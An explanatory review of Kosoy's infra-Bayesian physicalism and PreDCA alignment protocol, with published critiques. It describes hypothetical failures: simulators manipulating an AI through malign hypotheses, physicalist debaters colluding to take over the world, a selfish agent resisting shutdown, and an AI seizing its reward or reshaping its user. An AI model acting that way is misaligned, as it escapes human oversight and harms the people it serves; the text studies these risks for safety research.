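A cartesian agent can favour a malign simulation hypothesis over real physics because it has to describe the universe through its own inputs. This requires what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into the pixels of a particular camera, and the signals to a particular robot arm into changes in the universe. They think bridge rules probably take more information to write down than the laws of physics, so a simplicity prior heavily penalises the true hypothesis.

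In Kosoy and Appel's example, Mu, a superintelligent agent in a hypothetical universe, simulates the surroundings of a cartesian AI called Kappa and makes Kappa's inputs easy to locate. If this makes the bridge rules 500 bits shorter, the simulation hypothesis starts with 2^500 times the weight of the true hypothesis, because a simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. The plan also requires Kappa to work out what Mu wants, which they think a capable enough AI could do.

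Cartesian agents also go wrong without an adversary. If someone threw a towel over its camera, a cartesian agent would be seriously unsure what happens under the towel, even though the laws of physics stay the same. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description from the camera's point of view, so the hypothesis that some physical constant changes when the pixels go black is only a few bits more complex for the agent than ordinary physics. A cartesian agent also can't make use of theories about its own origins, because it takes its own existence for granted. People, by contrast, count evolution's explanation of why they exist as evidence for the theory, and they use the theory to predict that bacteria will develop resistance to antibiotics.

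Kosoy and Appel argue that learning a rule can take far longer than its length suggests. For example, an agent that has to guess a password gets no useful feedback from a wrong guess, so each extra digit multiplies the learning time. They are replying to the argument that bridge rules are easy to learn because an ideal Bayesian makes only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes before it has learned a thousand-bit rule. That argument also fails against Mu, because Mu's hypothesis predicts correctly until a mistake matters.

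### Hypotheses about computations and physics together

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the universe from no one's point of view, using two sets of possibilities. The set Φ contains the possible states of the physical universe, where a "state" can be an entire history. These states can be described in different terms in different hypotheses, such as atoms, quantum fields or tennis balls. The set Γ contains what Kosoy and Appel call computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. Mathematics fixes all the outputs, but the agent does not know them, so Γ has a member in which a program that computes some distant digit of π returns 7 and another in which it returns 8.

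A hypothesis is a joint belief about Φ and Γ, that is, about which physical situations go with which program outputs. For example, if a computer on a desk is running a program, the number on its screen should match the program's output. The agent starts with a simplicity prior over such beliefs and uses its observations to learn which programs affect the physical world, and how.

These beliefs are infra-Bayesian, so a hypothesis can leave a program's output entirely open instead of giving it a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The theory needs it, and the reason is easier to see in an example.

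### The bridge transform in a toy universe

The agent now needs a test for whether a universe is running a given program. Kosoy told Filan, informally, that a universe is running a program if the physical universe would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform formalizes this test.

As an example, suppose a universe has two programs, P and Q, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The only visible thing in it is a lamp. According to the hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when P outputs 1, Q has no effect on it, and nothing is known about either output. The four computational universes, with P's output written first, are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

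The bridge transform pairs each physical state with sets of computational universes. A set represents what the physical state reveals about the outputs, so a smaller set means the state reveals more. The set must include the true outputs, and the hypothesis must still allow the lamp's actual state if the true outputs are replaced with any others in the set. Suppose the lamp is on and the true outputs are (1,1).

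| Set of computational universes | Which programs run | Does the set pass? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Neither | No, because it includes cases where P outputs 0 and the lamp is on |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | Only Q | No, for the same reason |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | Only P | Yes |
| (1,1) alone | Both | Yes |

P runs in every case that passes, so the agent can be sure that this universe runs P. It cannot be sure about Q, because the last row also passes. Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform can establish that a program is running but never that it is not.

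The exact definition in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* extends the test to probabilities. Take a weighted collection of triples (y, α, x), where y is a computational universe, α is a set containing y, and x is a physical state. For any function s from Γ to Γ, replace each y with s(y), discard the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The collection belongs to the bridge transform if, for every s, what remains is one of the distributions that the original hypothesis allows, possibly with some of the weight missing.

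The physical state can also reveal how two programs' outputs are related without revealing either output. If the lamp were on exactly when P and Q had different outputs, a lit lamp would leave two possible output pairs, (0,1) and (1,0). Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between the computations.

A noisy lamp gives an intermediate answer. Suppose there is only one program, and the lamp is on 90% of the time if the program outputs 1 and 30% of the time if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 30% for "on" and 10% for "off", or 40% in total. The lamp therefore behaves as if its state were independent of the program's output 40% of the time and matched it the other 60%. Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform also gives 40% as the maximum probability that the program does not run.

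The lamp example also shows why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty. If P outputs 1 with certainty under a hypothesis, then every set that passes the test contains only universes where P outputs 1. P then counts as running even if nothing in the physical world depends on it. Kosoy remarks that the universe is always running 2 + 2 in this sense. Something similar happens if the hypothesis assigns exact probabilities to the outputs, so for an ordinary Bayesian more or less every program is always running.

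### How the agent finds itself, and what it can care about

The agent knows its own source code, so it can apply the test to itself. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers its own program with the red room as input and compares two possible outputs, raising the left hand and raising the right. If the universe would look different in the two cases under the hypothesis, then the hypothesis says that the universe is running the program on that input, and so predicts this observation.

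The true hypothesis no longer needs bridge rules, so it isn't penalized for them. The towel also stops being a problem, because a law of physics with an exception for one particular camera has to describe that camera in physical terms, which is complicated. Mu can still simulate the agent, but its hypothesis no longer has an overwhelming advantage. Kosoy and Appel expect, but have not proved, that an algorithm which acts only when several plausible hypotheses agree could then resist the attack. Their theorems establish basic properties of the bridge transform and show that, under certain conditions, a physicalist agent gets the same results as a cartesian one in a world that has a cartesian boundary. They have not proved any regret bounds.

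In this theory, a universe either runs a program on a given input or does not (perhaps with some probability), and running it eighty times is no different from running it once. Kosoy defends this by questioning what would count as two copies. Two servers in separate rooms might, but it is less clear whether a single computer would if it performed every calculation twice to catch errors, or if it had thicker wires.

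Values also concern computations. Each hypothesis describes the physical world in its own terms, so a utility function over physical states would need new bridge rules for each one. Kosoy and Appel instead define utility over the outputs of programs and what physics reveals about them. An agent that wants diamonds would adopt a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and would want the universe to run computations of that physics containing many diamonds. A simulated diamond is then worth as much as a real one, which Kosoy accepts. This definition helps with alignment because a human and an AI have different senses and ways of acting, and a utility function that refers to neither senses nor actions is easier to transfer between them.

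All these examples treat the universe as classical, but the real one is quantum. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) applies the bridge transform to a toy agent in a quantum environment. The agent's hypothesis includes the usual quantum probabilities for each measurable quantity but leaves open how different quantities are correlated. The transform then gives an answer about which copies of the agent exist, each having made different observations. Kosoy considers quantum mechanics a good test of the theory because physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world.

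### Scoring a program as an agent

Finding a program in the world does not show that it wants anything. To measure this, Kosoy and Appel ask how hard it would be to do as well as the program does. Take a program G and a utility function U, and pick a policy at random from some baseline distribution. Then

g = −log₂(probability that the random policy achieves at least as much utility as G's own policy)

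If one policy in a thousand does as well as G, g is about 10 bits. Calculating g requires a way to determine what would have happened if G had followed a different policy. To do this, the theory considers only computational universes in which G follows that policy, with an exception for false memories. If someone starts a copy of G partway through a history that the universe never ran, the agent is not responsible for what that copy does.

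A program can easily get a high g with a contrived utility function. For example, a table perfectly satisfies a utility function that rewards being exactly that table. Tamsin Leake's summary of a talk by Kosoy, *PreDCA* (2022), therefore includes a penalty K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The candidate program's score as an agent with goal U is g − K(U), and the probability that U is its goal is proportional to 2^(g − K(U)).

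Suppose a program controls an unreliable lamp for twenty rounds. At the start of each round, a fault leaves the lamp on or off at random. The program can then press a switch that reverses the lamp's state, or do nothing. It presses the switch whenever the lamp is off, so every round ends with the lamp on. If the baseline treats both options as equally likely in every round, all 2^20 (1,048,576) sequences of choices are equally likely.

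Only one sequence keeps the light on in all twenty rounds, so the goal "keep the light on" has a g of 20. The goal "do exactly what was done" also has a g of 20, because only one sequence satisfies it. The two goals differ in their penalty for length. Suppose "keep the light on" takes 6 bits to write down. The rival goal needs a similar instruction plus a list of twenty choices. Random faults determined that list, so it generally can't be compressed below about 20 bits, and the whole goal takes about 26. Subtracting each length from g gives scores of 14 and −6, which makes "keep the light on" about a million times more probable.

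The result is less clear if the program makes mistakes. Suppose it leaves the room dark in rounds 7 and 13. There are 211 sequences with at most two dark rounds.

| Possible goal | Sequences that do at least as well | g | Length in bits | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the light on | 211 | 12.3 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Keep the light on, except in rounds 7 and 13 | 1 | 20 | about 16 | about 4 |
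| Do exactly what was done | 1 | 20 | 26 | −6 |

The sensible goal still wins, but it is now only about five times more probable than a goal that treats both mistakes as intentional.

### The goal of being a particular brain

A commenter on Leake's post described an extreme case of this problem, a goal that gives a utility of 1 for acting exactly as a particular person's brain would and 0 for anything else. The goal is very long because it contains a copy of the brain, but its length is fixed, while its g grows with every recorded choice. With enough choices, the person's only inferred goal is to behave exactly as they do. An AI that adopted this goal would have learned nothing useful, since by that standard the person has never made a mistake.

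Suppose, for illustration, that the brain takes a million bits to describe, the person's real goal takes a thousand, and the person picks the better of two options 90% of the time. Each new choice adds one bit to the g of the brain-copy goal but only about 0.53 bits to the g of the real goal, because many other policies are also right 90% of the time. The brain-copy goal therefore overtakes the real one after about 2.1 million choices. The brain-copy goal would never catch up if the person made no mistakes.

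A plain list of actions would not be enough, although a reply in the same thread argued that it would. The reply reasoned that each added action makes the goal one symbol longer but divides the share of matching policies by N, the number of options, so the score would grow without limit whenever N is more than 2. But naming one of N options takes log₂ N bits, which exactly cancels the gain. The brain-copy objection still works because a brain of fixed length can generate any number of actions.

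Both versions assume a uniform baseline, in which every sequence of actions is equally likely. Kosoy and Appel suggested a simplicity prior over policies instead. As explained in the discussion under Leake's post, this blocks the objection because the brain is one of the policies in the baseline. If the brain takes a million bits to describe, its weight is about 2^(−1,000,000), and the combined weight of the policies that match its behaviour can never fall below that. The g of the brain-copy goal therefore stops growing at about a million bits, and the penalty of a million bits cancels it. The real goal can still score well. If every policy that serves it as well as the person does takes at least 900,000 bits to describe, its g is roughly 900,000 and its penalty is only a thousand.

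As a side effect, the lamp controller scores close to zero under the new baseline, because "press the switch when the lamp is off" is a very short policy that does just as well. A program now counts as a strong agent only if no simple policy can match it. That seems reasonable for people, but it makes the AI's inferences about someone's goals depend heavily on which policies its designer treats as simple.

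Another commenter worried that the penalty favours goals that are too simple. Suppose one utility function values happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals, while another captures what people would want if they understood more. Ordinary human behaviour might serve both about equally well. The chemical version is probably shorter, so the inference would select it, even though putting everyone's brain in a vat would score well on it. A simplicity prior over policies doesn't help here, because the error is in choosing between two goals that fit the person's behaviour equally well.

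A practical difficulty is that no algorithm can compute K(U) in general. Leake's answer was that the AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses about it, as it would about other mathematical facts it cannot calculate.

### Running a program or knowing its output

Martín Soto questioned whether the bridge transform finds running programs. He considered two programs that investigate the same axioms. One looks for a model of the axioms, which would show that they are consistent, and the other looks for a contradiction, so at most one can succeed. Even if the universe runs only one of them, a different result for the other would require a different universe, so both count as running by Kosoy's test. Soto concluded that the transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which are not always the programs it runs.

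The same effect occurs in the toy universe. If the hypothesis also includes the rule that Q's output is always the opposite of P's, then (1,0) is the only possibility left when the lamp is lit. Q now counts as running, even though it isn't connected to anything.

This would be serious if it made the AI see people who do not exist. Soto described a program that simulates a room containing a human and a computer. The computer searches for a contradiction in the axioms and shocks the human if it finds one, and the program outputs whether the human screamed. Suppose everyone knows that either this search or a search for a model of the axioms will succeed before a deadline. The search for a model, which is simple, then reveals whether the simulated human would scream. Does a computer that runs only the simple search also contain a suffering human?

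Kosoy answered that it does not. Simulating a room with a human in it involves many computations besides the last one, including everything the human does before then. The simple search reveals one bit about the scream and nothing about the rest, so the bridge transform would not find the human there. Soto accepted this. Kosoy thereby concedes that the transform detects information, but a mind involves so many outputs that a universe is unlikely to contain information about all of them without running something equivalent to that mind.

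Kosoy and Appel had raised a related doubt themselves. If a hypothesis states a mathematical fact, the transform always counts that fact as physically present, so which computations a universe is running seems to depend partly on what the agent believes. They suggested that rational physicalist agents might still come to agree on which these are, and listed a proof of this as future work. Agreement matters for alignment because the AI and its user cannot share a utility function over running computations unless they agree on which ones are running.

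### The monotonicity principle

The transform never rules out that a program is running, which limits the preferences a physicalist agent can have. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, in which every program it doesn't want running is already running.

Suppose that P is someone enjoying a meal and Q is someone in agony, and that the agent assigns +1 to running P and −10 to running Q. If the universe visibly runs both, the total is −9. If it visibly runs only P, Q might still be running somewhere, so the worst case is again −9. If it visibly runs neither, the worst case is −10. The agent therefore gains nothing by stopping Q and behaves as if Q had a value of zero. Under what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make things worse. They proved that an agent whose preferences violate the principle acts just like one whose preferences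 obey it.

The theory leaves room for hidden computations because a more detailed description of the world can always reveal new ones. A universe described as tennis balls may turn out to contain bacteria, and one described as quantum fields may contain something smaller. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent's knowledge of which programs are running to become more precise as its description of the world becomes more detailed. If the agent were certain that a program was not running, a more detailed description might contradict it.

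The principle has strange consequences. The destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world can never be bad, however much its inhabitants suffer. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome, which gives it a strong reason to resist being shut down. Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, and the theory needs an extension that covers minds like theirs.
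- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- People who seem to prefer death to some kinds of life really expect that something may follow death.
- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

They also argued that an AI that followed the principle might do little harm in practice. If it learned the user's preferences, it would go wrong when choosing between the end of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no reason to. The exception they noted was an AI serving several users, which might give each of them a separate world, and Alice's could contain things that Bob considers atrocities. They acknowledged that they might have overlooked other ways it could fail.

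David Matolcsi strongly disagreed in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023). He imagined offering an agent a deal in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years. The agent always assumes the worst, so it assumes that unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain countless copies of this torture. It makes no such assumption about the ice cream, because ice cream is good. One more copy of the torture therefore adds almost nothing, provided that identical copies matter less as their number grows, and the agent accepts the deal.

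Matolcsi concluded that the flaw lies in infra-Bayesianism itself, not just in its physicalist version. Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent also assumes that anything might be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism includes this assumption because the assumption gives the theory good mathematical properties when descriptions become more detailed. Kosoy conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary. She added that she was not proposing to build a powerful AI on her current philosophical assumptions. In a later review of her own post, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

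The principle also affects which protocols the theory can support. In AI safety via debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judges between them. This requires one side's gain to be the other's loss, but if a utility function and its negative both obey the principle, the function must be constant. Kosoy expected physicalist debaters to cooperate instead, taking over the world and then running each other's programs with inputs that showed them winning. Giving an AI a short planning horizon fails for a reason unrelated to monotonicity. A physicalist agent cares about which inputs its program receives, not when, so it could take over first and then run itself on whatever early inputs it liked best. Kosoy concluded that adding physicalism to a protocol that does not learn the user's values would make it much more dangerous.

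### The version without monotonicity

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents the resulting theory. The basic objects are the same, including the finite set Γ and its subsets, but the requirements on a hypothesis are weaker. Roughly, if a program's output determines whether another program runs, the first program must run too, and if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe must run both or neither. The second requirement keeps the feature that Soto criticised.

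To turn a physical theory into a hypothesis of this kind, Kosoy uses a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts with the cases from the original transform in which physics reveals as little as possible about the outputs, and adds only the cases that result from swapping outputs within a set. A program then runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. In the toy universe where the lamp shows P's output, the original transform left open whether Q runs, but under the conservative transform it does not. The agent that assigned −10 to Q now values this universe at +1 instead of −9, so it has a reason to prevent Q from running.

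Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021, which kept only the cases where the fewest programs run. They rejected it because it stopped working well when descriptions became more detailed, which they expected to interfere with learning. Kosoy thinks the new requirements are well justified, and they still hold when an agent mixes several hypotheses. However, she believes part of the old asymmetry remains. An agent can learn that a program is running but can never learn with confidence that a program is not running, which limits the performance guarantees anyone could prove for it.

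## PreDCA: working out which agent created the AI and assisting it

The designer of a delegating agent connects it to its advisor, so the agent doesn't have to work out who the advisor is. Without such a connection, an AI has to find the right person in its model of the world. PreDCA, Kosoy's 2022 protocol, does this in three steps: precursor detection, classification and assistance. It uses the bridge transform to find the programs that a hypothetical universe is running, and the agency score to infer their goals.

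The protocol starts from the fact that the people an AI should help could have prevented it from existing. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for all the agents who had that power. If one of them appears to be running a simulation to manipulate the AI, the AI discards the hypothesis. Otherwise, it picks out the humans among them and adopts their goals.

Suppose an engineer starts an AI on a computer in her office, while a cat lies under the desk beside the power cable. A civilisation 10,000 light years away has had spacecraft for a million years but has never visited Earth. The AI considers the hypothesis that a simulator is running a copy of the office to influence the AI.

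### Detecting precursors

Call the AI G and some other agent H. Under a given hypothesis, H is a precursor of G if H could have followed a policy that would have stopped G's program from running. What H actually did doesn't matter, nor does whether H knew about the AI. The engineer is a precursor because she could have left the AI switched off. The cat, the civilisation and the simulator are also precursors, because the cat could have chewed through the cable, the civilisation could have invaded Earth before anyone built a computer, and the simulator could have decided not to run the simulation.

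Agents that exist only because of something the AI does are not precursors. Suppose the AI writes a chatbot that is delighted with whatever the AI does. When the AI applies the bridge transform, it leaves its own policy unspecified, so the hypothesis doesn't determine whether the chatbot's program runs, and the AI doesn't detect the chatbot. Without this restriction, the AI could create an easily pleased agent and serve it instead of the engineer.

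The definition fails when a hypothesis already implies that H creates the AI. To consider what would happen if the engineer did not start the AI, the AI keeps only the possibilities in which she does not start it. If she starts it in every possibility the hypothesis allows, none are left and the AI gets a contradiction, so the test fails for the person who most obviously created the AI.

Leaving her choice completely open doesn't help, because the AI plans for the worst possibility within each hypothesis, which here is that she never starts it. Nothing the AI does would then matter, so the hypothesis has practically no influence on its decisions, as if it had been refuted.

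Kosoy considered several ways around this. Hypotheses that fix the engineer's choice might take so long to describe that they carry little weight. Alternatively, the engineer's choice might depend on how she expects the AI to behave, as Omega's choice of question depended on the player's answers. If she starts the AI only when she expects it to be helpful, the AI can ensure its own existence by being helpful. The hypothesis then still matters, and the test works because the hypothesis leaves her choice open.

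She also proposed changing the test so that the AI considers weaker versions of the hypothesis, called coarsenings, which allow everything the original allows and more. One drops the claim that the engineer starts the AI but keeps the claim that the AI runs only if she does. The AI can then consider what happens if she leaves it off, and it finds that she is a precursor. Kosoy first suggested using only coarsenings that are not much more complex to describe than the original. In a neater version, the AI takes all the coarsenings, weighted by simplicity, applies the change in the engineer's behaviour to the whole collection and rescales what remains. Kosoy regarded possible conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor as one of the protocol's main weaknesses, and thought that only further mathematical work could give enough confidence in it.

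### Sorting them into benign, malign and irrelevant

Most of the precursors have nothing to do with what the AI should do. The AI therefore has to sort them into three classes:

- **Benign:** humans, including the engineer.
- **Irrelevant:** nonhuman agents that really do belong to the AI's past, such as the cat and the distant civilisation.
- **Malign:** agents such as the simulator, whose presence suggests a malign simulation hypothesis.

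The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. Kosoy suggested that a classifier could identify these precursors using each agent's agency score and computing resources, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and information about other AIs. She required only that it find a malign precursor in most malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

The filter can't replace physicalism as a defence, because catching most of these hypotheses is enough only if they don't start with too much weight. In Kosoy and Appel's example of a cartesian AI, the simulation hypothesis starts with 2^500 times the weight of the true one. If a filter missed a billionth of that weight, the simulation would still outweigh the truth by a factor of more than 10^141. Under physicalism, the simulation doesn't have this advantage. If the two started with equal weight and the filter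 missed 1% of the simulations by weight, the simulations would be left with about 1% of the total.

The distant civilisation is the hardest case in the example. In Kosoy's short outline of PreDCA, the AI discards a hypothesis if some precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. That rule would discard a true description of a galaxy that contains such a civilisation. Her fuller description avoids this by making nonhuman agents in the AI's real past irrelevant, but the classifier still has to recognise those agents. A civilisation that has left Earth alone may have similar intelligence and computing power to one that runs simulations, so the classifier could be too strict and make the AI discard the true hypothesis, or too lenient and let it keep hypotheses that involve simulators.

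Kosoy said at the time that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because the problem requires knowledge from outside computer science.

### Assisting the humans who remain

In each remaining hypothesis, the AI infers the goals of the benign precursors and combines them. It also has to combine the results across hypotheses. Kosoy mentioned that the AI could either put the utility functions on a common scale and add them up, or hold a vote in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to its weight. For the vote she suggested a maximal lottery, a rule that selects the option that beats every other head to head, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among strong options.

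The choice matters if a malign hypothesis gets through the filter. Suppose one has 1% of the weight, and its simulator wants the AI to do something that would lose the engineer 0.5% of the value at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, complying has an expected gain of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.005, so an AI that adds up utilities complies. In a vote, the other 99% of the weight counts against the act, so the AI refuses.

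The AI uses the goals that people had before it could affect them. Otherwise it could do well by turning the engineer into someone easier to satisfy. It can still consider more than her past actions, because in this theory an agent is a program, and the program also determines what she would do in situations she has never faced.

A delegative agent cannot tell why someone turns down the chess game against Kasparov. An AI with a good enough model of the person could work out whether they would accept the same offer against a beginner. The theory also counts an agent's use of its own computing resources, which Kosoy compares to its conscious thoughts, as part of its policy. In principle, the AI could therefore learn from a person's reasons for declining as well as from the decision.

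### Singling out the user

Combining the goals of all human precursors would include many people. The engineer's great-grandmother would count, because she could have prevented the AI from existing by having no children. Kosoy noted that the definition might include every human who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids, so she added a method for finding the user, based on how closely each agent interacts with the AI.

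To find out whether one agent affects another, the AI imagines the first agent acting at random for a while. It then calculates the mutual information between those actions and the second agent's observations, which is the number of bits that the actions and observations reveal about each other. Suppose the AI displays 1,000 symbols, each chosen at random from a set of 32. Each symbol carries 5 bits, so an engineer who sees the whole screen receives 5,000 bits. A cat under the desk may receive only a few bits, from the sound of the fan.

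The AI also considers influence in the other direction, from each agent's actions to the AI's observations. It then looks for agents that it can affect and that can affect it in return within some time t of its start. The engineer can read the screen and type an answer in ten seconds, while a colleague who reads a printout the next morning takes a day. A signal to the distant civilisation and back takes at least 20,000 years, because no signal travels faster than light.

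The user is roughly the precursor with the shortest round trip. However, a camera cannot record every nerve signal from the engineer's brain, so it isn't obvious how much information to require before counting her actions as having reached the AI. Kosoy's answer was to set the time limit t so that only the user should be able to complete the round trip within it, and then have the AI choose the agent that does so with the most information.

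| Agent | How it could have prevented the AI | Class | Round trip with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | By leaving it switched off | Benign | About 10 seconds, with thousands of bits |
| Cat | By chewing the cable | Irrelevant | Seconds, with a few bits |
| Distant civilisation | By invading Earth | Irrelevant, if the classifier gets it right | At least 20,000 years |
| Simulator | By not running the simulation | Malign | Possibly shorter than the engineer's |
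| Chatbot written by the AI | It could not | Not a precursor | Microseconds |

If the AI chose its user by closeness alone, it would pick the chatbot, so it still has to check for precursors. The simulator can read everything the AI writes and change anything the AI sees, so it could be even closer to the AI than the engineer is. Kosoy therefore did not at first expect user detection to replace the filter for malign agents.

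She later simplified this part of the protocol. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI starts up in a room with the user, which creates a short, tight causal loop that it shares with no other agent early in its history. The AI discards any hypothesis with no user or with more than one. If the engineer and the simulator both pass the threshold for counting as a user, the AI discards the hypothesis without having to judge whether the simulator is malign. But the designer has to set the threshold carefully, because mutual information measures what reaches an agent's senses, not what the agent understands. A cat watching the screen from the desk might receive much of the information the engineer does. If the cat counted as a second user, the AI would discard the true hypothesis.

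### Why Kosoy expects this to give the right goals

Many alignment researchers divide the problem into outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which means making sure that the trained system pursues it. Kosoy proposed PreDCA as a solution to both.

For outer alignment, PreDCA bases the AI's goal on what the engineer was like before the AI started, which leaves no signal for the AI to tamper with. By contrast, an AI that maximises a reward has a reason to seize control of the reward, and one that follows a person's stated preferences has a reason to influence what they say.

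The inferred goal may still be ambiguous, because people are imperfect agents and several utility functions can fit one person's behaviour. Kosoy suspected that the AI could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps with some risk-averse method. But if the engineer's behaviour fits both her considered wishes and the goal of maximising certain brain chemicals, an arbitrary choice might end with everyone's brain in a vat. A risk-averse AI that still considered both goals possible would avoid this outcome, because it is terrible by her considered wishes.

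An AI that knows the right goal can still cause a disaster through ignorance of the world. To prevent this, Kosoy suggested combining PreDCA with the Hippocratic principle, which roughly requires the AI to do no harm by the user's standards.

### Why she expects it to resist malign models

The main concern in inner alignment is that training might produce a mesa-optimiser, an agent inside the AI that pursues a goal the designers never specified. Kosoy's argument that PreDCA avoids this has three steps:

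1. The AI learns a model of the world and then calculates the best policy from the model. It never trains the policy directly.
2. Calculating a policy from a given model involves no learning, so Kosoy suspects that it can't create a mesa-optimiser. Any mesa-optimiser must therefore be part of a hypothesis about the world.
3. Any plausible physicalist hypothesis that contains one must look like a malign simulation hypothesis, and the AI discards those.

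The second step assumes that learning and control are cleanly separated, which Kosoy acknowledged may not be true in modern deep reinforcement learning. Such systems often learn a value function, which estimates how good each situation or action is, and she proposed treating it as part of the hypothesis. But the AI would then have to search for hidden agents in something that doesn't describe a universe, and the tests for precursors apply only to universes.

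A dangerous agent could also enter through a program that the AI runs on an outside computer. While testing code, for example, the AI might start a hostile program that breaks into the AI's own system. Running the computations in encrypted form and adding some randomness to the AI's use of the computer, so that it never optimises that use too hard, were the only other defences Kosoy knew of that would work with her earlier protocols. She argued that in PreDCA the AI would discard the malign hypotheses that could lead it to run such a program before acting on them. Her argument assumes that an attack requires the AI to use the outside computer.

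### Soto's objections

Soto (2022), who had already summarised PreDCA for other alignment researchers, argued in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that the protocol would permanently affect the future, even if the user wanted later generations to make their own decisions. The AI would act on messy patterns in the behaviour of particular people at a particular time, and Soto doubted that any theory could separate their values from the biases and quirks of their civilisation.

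Kosoy replied that she did not think locking in values was a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her position, people can only try to satisfy the preferences they have, which may include wanting humanity to keep developing. He agreed, although he thought most effective altruists would not. Her reply answers the objection that people today shouldn't shape the future according to their values, but not Soto's doubt about whether the AI could infer those values correctly by telling them apart from biases.

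He also objected that attackers in a simulation hypothesis can resemble humans as closely as they need to, so the classifier's model of human thought would have to be extremely precise to exclude them. The model could describe only how humans compute, because recognising human bodies would require the AI to translate between different theories of physics. His main underlying worry was that the AI must search an enormous space of hypotheses to find the true one. Since the chosen hypotheses determine the AI's actions, this space might be as large as the space of possible programs for the AI. Designers would then return to their original problem, with only approximate methods for removing dangerous candidates.

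By the time of this exchange, in November 2022, Kosoy no longer thought she needed a cognitive model of humans or separate methods of pruning. She was relying more on user detection and on a conjecture that the AI and the user would come to share the same beliefs. She also rejected the idea that a huge variety of attacks makes defence impossible, since cryptographers have protocols that resist every possible attack under certain assumptions. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that PreDCA does the same. The comparison shows that such a result is possible in principle, but cryptographic protocols already exist in exact form, whereas PreDCA's central definitions were still changing.

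### Can a simulator take the user's place?

Soto further argued that a simulator could make microscopic changes to the simulation in response to the AI, and could perceive the AI's output faster than the simulated engineer. User detection would then identify the simulator as the AI's user.

Kosoy answered that every agent within the threshold counts as a user, not just the closest one. Suppose the threshold is one minute. A simulator that reacts within a microsecond counts as a user, but so does the engineer, and the AI discards the hypothesis because it contains two users. If the simulator is outside the threshold, the engineer is the only user, and the AI serves her even under the false hypothesis.

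The AI would choose to assist the simulator only if the simulator could disqualify the engineer. Kosoy argued that it cannot, because the simulation has to match everything the AI sees, including how the engineer responds to it. Soto pointed out that the AI never knows every detail of the engineer's brain, so the simulator could delay signals in her brain without the AI noticing. But a delay that slight wouldn't disqualify her. If she takes ten seconds to answer, a few extra milliseconds leave her well within a one-minute threshold. Bringing her to the threshold would take a delay of fifty seconds, which would contradict what the AI observes.

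Kosoy thought a crude simulation was a bigger problem. The simulator might model the engineer just well enough to fool the AI, but not well enough for the AI to recognise the simulated engineer as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user, and the hypothesis would survive. She suggested that the AI might accept coarsely simulated agents as possible users. She also thought that any simulation good enough to fool the AI might have to contain an agent with much the same goals as the engineer, which would remove the problem. She left the question for when the mathematics was better understood.

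### Optimisers in the updating procedure

In a separate exchange, Soto questioned the claim that a mesa-optimiser must be part of a hypothesis. A real AI could not check every hypothesis by brute force, so it would need complicated shortcuts for updating its beliefs. An optimiser might arise in those shortcuts without appearing in any hypothesis as a simulator. The optimiser could, for example, favour hypotheses that misdescribe the engineer slightly, in just the way needed to change what the AI does.

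Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that researchers had proved, or at least had good reason to conjecture, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than a collection of ever-better heuristics. Such results already exist for simpler learning algorithms, including some for small Markov decision processes. An algorithm with this guarantee might use shortcuts, but they could not keep leading it to a false hypothesis. Soto accepted this and said he had not accounted for the role of mathematical guarantees in the protocol.

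The reply explains how the protocol is supposed to work, but nobody has such an algorithm for a powerful AI. Kosoy believed that deep learning has guarantees nobody has yet worked out. Researchers would have to discover them and modify deep learning to provide the right ones, or invent a different algorithm. She expected either to be difficult but was cautiously optimistic, partly because it is easier to look for an algorithm when one knows exactly which mathematical property it must have.

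The same exchange led her to qualify the argument about outside computers. She now hoped to give the AI prior beliefs about the side effects of running programs, for example that the vast majority of programs won't hack anything. An AI that was too worried about side effects would never run a program and so never learn which ones were safe, like the Bayesian agent that never raises its left arm. An AI that was too confident in the safety of programs might run one that attacked it. Making the computer itself more secure would widen the range of priors that avoid both errors.

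### What is left of delegation

PreDCA has no action that hands a decision to a person and no channel for giving the AI instructions. The AI treats anything the engineer types as it treats its other observations, as evidence about the world and about the goals she had before the AI started. While it is unsure of those goals, it may ask her a question or wait, but only because doing so serves the goals it has inferred so far.

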